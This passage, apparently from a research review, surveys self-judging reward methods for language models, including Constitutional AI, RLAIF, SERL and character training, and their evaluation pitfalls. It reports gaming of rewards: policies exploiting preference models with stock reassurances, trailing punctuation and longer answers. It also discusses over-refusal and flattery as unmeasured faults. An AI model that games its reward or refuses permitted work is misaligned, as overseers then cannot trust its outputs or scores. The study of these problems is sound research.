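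A judge can score much higher than this on a fixed test and still train a poor policy. Skywork-RM-V2, a separate reward model, ranked answers correctly 86.4% of the time on RewardBench 2, but the policy trained with it averaged 59.7%, the lowest in the comparison. Li and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimisation of a fixed reward.

Small differences between versions of EvoLM deserve caution. The policy averaged 67.9% with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge. Another account of the work, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, reports 70.0% with a judge of the same size when rubrics earned a reward of 1 for a correct ranking and 0 otherwise.

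### Reference rubrics beside self-written ones

A reference rubric brings in outside evidence more directly. *Think-with-Rubrics*, which the first section introduced, compared rewards based on reference rubrics, the model's own rubrics and both together. The table shows how each reward affected the model's answers and its rubrics. The last three columns give a Qwen judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 when it used the model's rubrics.

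| Training reward | Instruction following | Rubrics, all subjects | Rubrics, mathematics | Rubrics, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.22 | 71.74 | 72.68 | 66.22 |
| Reference rubrics only | 56.81 | 74.55 | 79.23 | 59.33 |
| Self-written rubrics only | 57.17 | 68.13 | 77.05 | 58.44 |
| Both | 57.88 | 73.63 | 80.33 | 61.11 |

The rewards differed mainly in how they affected the rubrics. Training only on self-written rubrics made those rubrics less useful for judging, while using reference rubrics made them more useful. The best results came after about 90 training steps, so the policy may not have trained long enough for worse rubrics to harm its answers. In a longer run, the model would keep learning to satisfy rubrics that were getting worse.

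Even with reference rubrics, the model's rubrics became better for judging mathematics but, as the safety column shows, worse for judging safety. This is further evidence against assuming that judgement carries over from one domain to another.

The run with only self-written rubrics also had outside help. The model had first learned from 5,000 examples generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash. A separate judge, trained on the verdicts of a larger Qwen model, then decided whether each answer met its rubric. That training had raised the judge's accuracy from 86.3% to 93.2%.

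### One answer from a stronger model

Writing a reference rubric for every prompt takes a lot of work. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one answer per prompt from a stronger teacher model. The small model then writes several answers of its own and scores them, with the teacher's answer included in its prompt as an example of good work. If the small model writes eight answers per prompt, the teacher writes one answer instead of judging all eight.

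The small model also scores the teacher's answer, and the program subtracts this score from that of each candidate to get a margin $r_k$. It converts the margins into target shares:

$$D_k \propto \sigma(\gamma r_k)\,e^{r_k/\tau}$$

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and γ and τ control how strongly the shares favour the best candidate. Suppose γ and τ are both 1, the teacher's answer scores 8, and three candidates score 8, 7 and 5. The margins are 0, −1 and −3, which give shares of about 83%, 16% and 0.4%. Training moves the policy's relative probabilities for the three candidates towards these shares. Unlike GRPO, this method gives nearly equal targets to candidates with nearly equal scores, so it doesn't amplify small amounts of noise.

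Kou and colleagues tested the method on six writing, mathematics and image tasks, with two small models on each. A large Qwen model compared the answers with GPT-4o's. In all twelve combinations of task and model, the method had a higher win rate than every alternative trained with reinforcement learning or DPO.

The teacher's answer was not enough by itself. With the teacher's answer and ordinary GRPO, the policy did worse in eleven of the twelve combinations than a policy trained with PPO on its own scores, without a teacher's answer during that stage. On geometry problems, for example, the Llama model's win rate was 45.7% before this stage, 45.2% with the teacher's answer and GRPO, 58.3% with self-scores and PPO, and 63.8% with the full method. Kou and colleagues did not test their target shares without the teacher's answer, so most of the benefit could come from the way the program uses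 the scores.

### Self-judging in DeepSeek-V4

At least one large open model from 2026 still learns from its own judgements. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion total parameters. On tasks that are easy to check, they learn from tests and rules. On other tasks, the policy grades answers using rubrics, so the developers no longer train a separate reward model to produce scores. Reinforcement learning trains the policy's judging and writing together. The outside evidence for this training includes a small but varied set of human annotations.

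DeepSeek's developers use this method to train specialist models in particular fields, then combine more than ten of them into one model. The combined model writes its own answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialists. This last stage uses no judge, so the combined model cannot learn to exploit its own verdicts. It can still learn habits that a specialist picked up while grading itself.

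*DeepSeek-V4* claims that training the two abilities together makes the scores highly robust and reduces the need for human annotations. Its description of the method does not report the judge's accuracy or compare the judge with a frozen one or a separate reward model. As with K2, it is therefore unknown how much self-judging contributed to the finished model.

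## Evidence from dialogue, summarisation and safety training

The effect of self-judgement on behaviour is easier to isolate in smaller experiments on dialogue, summarisation and safety than in finished models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4. In some of the earliest experiments, people compared answers from trained and untrained models.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. Instead, a language model applied a short list of written principles, called a constitution. The largest models had 52 billion parameters, and training had three steps.

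1. An assistant that RLHF had made helpful, but not harmless, answered prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It criticised each answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, four times per prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites and on ordinary helpful answers.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model, usually one with no training as an assistant, read both answers and a principle, and gave a probability that each answer was the better one.
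3. The researchers trained a preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Its scores were the reward for the final policy.

A frozen model related to the policy supplied the harmlessness labels and people supplied the helpfulness labels, so the final policy never learned directly from its own judgements. The first step is the closest to self-critique, because the same model writes, criticises and rewrites the responses, but this step trains the model by imitation, without a reward.

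Crowdworkers talked to two models at a time and chose the better reply at each turn. They found the final policy clearly more harmless than both the fine-tuned model from step 1 and an assistant trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The gain came with little loss of helpfulness. When the judge reasoned before comparing the answers, the policy became slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

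Part of the lead over the assistant trained on human labels may come from a change in instructions. The people who labelled that assistant's training data tended to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". In the new tests, the researchers told crowdworkers that when replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the question and explained its objection. Bai and colleagues suspect that the older assistant scored lower because it was trained to a different standard. New human labels under the new instructions would have made the comparison fairer.

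Too much training also made some policies overly harsh, or led them to answer most hostile prompts by telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". This is a wording exploit like those described earlier, except that here the policy exploited a separate preference model.

### The principles and the judgement

The gain in harmlessness could come more from the principles, which people wrote, than from the model's judgement. Bai and colleagues tested part of this by leaving out the critique and asking the model to rewrite its answer directly. Critiques helped small models but made almost no difference to large ones. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its first rewrite usually removed most of the harmful content. The improvement seems to have come mostly from the instruction to remove such content, with the accuracy of the critique mattering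 little.

Using more principles did not make the rewrites noticeably more harmless, though it made them more varied. The wording of the principles seemed to matter more than their number. When the researchers reworded them to discourage accusatory answers, the policy's behaviour appeared to improve, but they report no measurement of this.

The researchers also had to correct the judge's confidence. A preference model learns to score two answers so that the gap between the scores matches the probability in the label, much like the margin in CREAM. If the judge gives one answer a probability of 98%, the ideal gap is log(0.98/0.02), or 3.9. A judge that reasons first usually strongly favours one answer, so its probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%, which reduces the largest gap to log(0.6/0.4), or 0.4. The answers keep the same order, but the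 difference in reward between them falls almost tenfold. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

There is no comparison with a judge that picks the better answer without being given a principle. That comparison would show how much the written rules add in steps 2 and 3.

Later work with small models suggests that principles help little if a model cannot apply them to its own text. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) edited the weights of several models to suppress refusals, then had them criticise and revise their harmful answers. Two models based on Llama removed the most harm. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 often failed to identify it, even though they scored well on a separate safety test. The edits had also lowered these two models' scores on tests of knowledge and morality, which may partly explain their failure. Llama 3.1 often identified the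 harmful content but only added a warning and left it in place.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the whole procedure with Llama 3 8B, using DPO for the last stage. The attack success rate fell by 40.8% and the helpfulness score by 9.8%, but the final model showed clear signs of collapse. Zhang concludes that self-improvement emerges only in more capable models. The evidence for this is weak because Zhang tested only one model of one size, and other experiments with small models have succeeded.

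### A judge no larger than the policy

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence from human evaluation on self-judgement. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the people who compare answers. The policy was the smallest of Google's PaLM 2 models, and the usual judge was the largest. In further runs, the judge was the same size as the policy.

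Three human raters ranked each set of answers from the trained policies and the starting policy. The table shows how often they preferred the trained policy. The last column gives the estimated rate if both answers had been equally long.

| Task | Source of the judgements | Reward | Human win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | People | Reward model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries | Largest PaLM 2 | Reward model | 71% | 59% |
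| Summaries | Model of the policy's size | Reward model | 68% | 59% |
| Summaries | Model of the policy's size | Judge's own score | 74% | 65% |
| Dialogue | People | Reward model | 64% | 61% |
| Dialogue | Largest PaLM 2 | Reward model | 63% | 61% |
| Dialogue | The starting policy itself | Judge's own score | 66% | – |

The last row shows self-critique in the strict sense, with a frozen judge, and people preferred the result. In the summarisation runs, the small judge was a general instruction-following version of the model, while the policy had already been trained on Reddit posts and their summaries.

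Length explains much of the gain on summaries. The policy trained with the largest judge wrote summaries averaging 164 characters, compared with 132 before training. Adjusting for length lowers that policy's win rate from 71% to 59%. Lee and colleagues don't give a length-adjusted figure for the last row of the table.

The small judge's success is surprising because it agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the largest model. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, it chose the same position 56% of the time, nearly always the second. They averaged every verdict over both orders, which largely cancelled this most common error, because a preference based only on position became a label close to 50:50 and had little effect on the reward model. If the averaged verdicts were no better than chance on the pairs where the judge chose by position, it must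 have agreed with people on about 79% of the others (0.56 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.79 ≈ 0.63).

For the direct method, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the program averages the possible ratings by their probability:

$$s(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x, y)$$

Suppose the judge gives one answer a 7, 8 or 9 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another answer the same ratings with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The most likely rating is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.7 and 7.8, so the answers don't tie. The program then rescales the score to between −1 and 1. Training used a value model, as PPO does, and did not divide by the standard deviation, so a difference this small had only a small effect.

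Raters preferred summaries from the small-judge policy trained on direct scores over those from the other small-judge policy 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that training a reward model loses some of the judge's information, and that the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. The small model may also have been better at rating one summary than at comparing two, given its strong position bias.

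The experiments also relied on steps outside the self-critique training. The researchers chose which version of each policy to show raters by shortlisting four checkpoints with high rewards, having a language model compare their answers with the starting policy's, and reading about a dozen examples. Trained policies often added extra full stops and spaces to the end of their summaries, possibly as a form of reward hacking, but the researchers deleted these before raters saw the summaries.

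One side result suggests that testing reward models in isolation can mislead. Labels from a more detailed prompt, which had the judge reason first, agreed with people slightly more often than labels from a basic prompt (78.0% against 76.1%), and people preferred the policy trained on them. But the reward model trained on those labels scored lower on held-out human preferences (74.2% against 77.9%), so a developer choosing by reward model accuracy would have picked the worse policy.

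### Training a model's character

Self-judgement can also train general traits, such as curiosity or frankness. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes this method for the Claude 3 models. Claude writes messages that a user might send, uses a list of desired traits to write several answers to each, and ranks the answers by how well they fit the traits. Anthropic then trains a preference model on the rankings. The method needs no human labels, but staff closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

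One of the traits is telling people the truth instead of what they want to hear. Anthropic publishes no measurements, so it is unknown whether training on this trait reduced flattery. The company says many users found Claude 3 more engaging, but adds that an engaging model doesn't necessarily have a good character.

Anthropic said when it published a new constitution in January 2026 that Claude still produces training data for future versions, including rankings of possible responses. The judge can therefore be an earlier model than the policy. Anthropic warned that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution, but in the announcement it did not separate the effect of the rankings from that of the other data.

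*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open alternative that doesn't need a judge to rank answers. A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, was given a constitution of about ten first-person statements and answered prompts in that character. The small model being trained answered the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then treated every answer from the stronger model as preferred and every answer from the small one as rejected. Finally, the small model was trained on 10,000 reflections it had written about its own character and 2,000 conversations it had held with itself.

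This procedure changed the character of three models, with 11 personas each. To measure the change, Maiya and colleagues let a model choose between two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and had GLM 4.5 Air infer its choice from its answer. Across about 150 traits, the average correlation between the three models' preferences rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Written principles can therefore shape a model's character without the model judging its own outputs, at least when a stronger model acts them out. However, GLM supplied both the training examples and the verdicts, so any quirk in how it interprets a trait would affect both.

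Training one trait can change others. *Side Effects of Character Training* tested the 11 published 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models on all 11 constitutions. The judges were the models themselves, the original Qwen and three commercial models. Verdicts from judges that the other judges rated highly counted for more. On average, a model gained 156 points on the constitution it was trained on. The scale is logarithmic, so the model received about $10^{156/400}$, or 2.5, times the original model's share of the judges' trust.

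The model trained on "goodness" gained only 15 points, and training on any other constitution, even one about being loving, lowered the goodness score. The sarcastic model scored 140 points above the original on the constitution for misaligned behaviour, compared with 115 for the model trained to be misaligned. This link between sarcasm and misalignment disappeared when the researchers put the sarcastic constitution in the prompt instead of training on it. These findings depend on the assumption that models which fit a constitution are also good judges of it, which the researchers doubt is true for misalignment.

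### Open-ended tasks in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments on open-ended tasks use much better models, but language models usually judge the outcome. In *SERL*, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on comparisons of its own answers also wrote news summaries and stories. GPT-4o compared 300 of its summaries with the original model's, in both orders. The trained model won 125 comparisons, lost 48 and tied 127, a win rate of 62.8% with ties counted as half a win. The standard error is about 2 points, so chance cannot explain the gain. On stories, the win rate was 61.5%. GPT-4 Turbo gave almost the same result as GPT-4o on the summaries.

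The trained model's summaries were 12% longer than the original model's and its stories 21% longer, and these win rates are not adjusted for length. *SERL* restricted length during training by ignoring comparisons between answers of very different lengths and giving more credit to winning answers that were short. Without these measures, the average summary soon grew to more than 1,000 tokens, compared with about 600.

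GPT-4o's judgments of stories also need checking against readers' judgments. Before any training, the small Qwen model's stories were already preferred by GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 81% of the time, and to GPT-4o's own 63.5% of the time. Readers might agree, but *SERL* reports no human ratings.

The same experiments show how much the earlier self-rewarding methods depended on human examples. *SERL* reran them on the same Qwen model without the supervised examples that had prepared the policy and judge. Plain self-rewarding lowered the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 1.1 points, while meta-rewarding raised it by 2.4 and *SERL*'s own method raised it by 7.5. When the researchers stopped swapping the order of the answers, *SERL*'s live judge became biased towards the second one, and the final win rate was 5.9 points lower.

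In medicine, *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) has the policy grade its own answers against the rubrics in HealthBench, and reports better performance on hard questions with fewer training resources. All its experiments use HealthBench, so they can't show whether the model gives better medical advice in ways the rubrics don't cover.

Ong and colleagues found mostly small gains with a frozen self-judge. These results depend less on an evaluator's taste, because the social tasks they used have annotated answers. Yuan and colleagues measured their gains in dialogue mainly by GPT-4's verdicts. RELC's gains were measured by automatic scores, apart from human ratings of its summaries.

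### What the outcome measures leave out

Training a model on its own judgements could plausibly make it refuse too much, flatter users or state falsehoods confidently. The main experiments rarely measured these faults separately.

| Training | Who judged the outcome | Over-refusal | Flattery | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Evasive replies counted against a model | No | No |
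| Lee and colleagues, small judge | Human raters | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 | Staff, with no published scores | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| *SERL* | GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and AlpacaEval 2.0 | No | No | No |

Lee and colleagues examined factual accuracy with the largest judge. In 70 examples, raters found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence between RLAIF and RLHF summaries.

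With the largest judge, raters considered 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% before training. A harmlessness score alone cannot reveal over-refusal, because a policy that refused every request would score 100%. Detecting over-refusal requires a second set of prompts containing innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process.

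People may enjoy flattery, so their preferences can fail to reveal it. A more direct test is to ask the model the same question with and without the user's opinion and count how often its answer changes to match. Finding factual errors requires checking claims against a source, since Saunders and colleagues found that people reading without help overlook many flaws.

A gain judged only by another language model establishes that the answers changed in a way that model prefers. Let *w* be the share of pairs in which people would prefer the trained policy. Let $e_+$ be the share in which the evaluating model wrongly favours the trained policy, and $e_-$ the share in which it wrongly favours the original. Without ties, the measured win rate is

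$$w_{\text{model}} = w + e_+ - e_-$$

Suppose the published results are a measured win rate of 63% and an evaluator that agrees with people on 75% of pairs, so that $e_+ + e_- = 25\%$. These two numbers are consistent with very different human win rates. If the evaluator's errors are random, the human win rate is 76%, because random errors pull the measured rate towards 50%. If all the errors favour the trained policy, the human win rate is only 38%, and training has made the answers worse.

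Agreement of 75% is within the normal range for people, who agree with one another on 73% to 77% of such summary comparisons, according to an estimate cited by Lee and colleagues. The errors matter if they favour something that training has added. This is a serious risk with self-critique if the evaluator and the self-judge favour similar outputs. The agreement between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo doesn't rule it out, since the two may share a bias.

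A developer can correct the measured win rate by having people judge a random sample of the same pairs. If the evaluator's win rate on 100 sampled pairs is 63% and people's is 55%, the correction is −8 points. With 75% agreement, the correction has a standard error of about 4.9 points, roughly the same as the error from using the 100 human verdicts alone, so the evaluator saves hardly any human work. With 95% agreement, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points, and several hundred extra verdicts from the model are worth collecting. The developer has to measure agreement on the trained policy's own answers, because those are the most likely to contain whatever the self-judge overrates.
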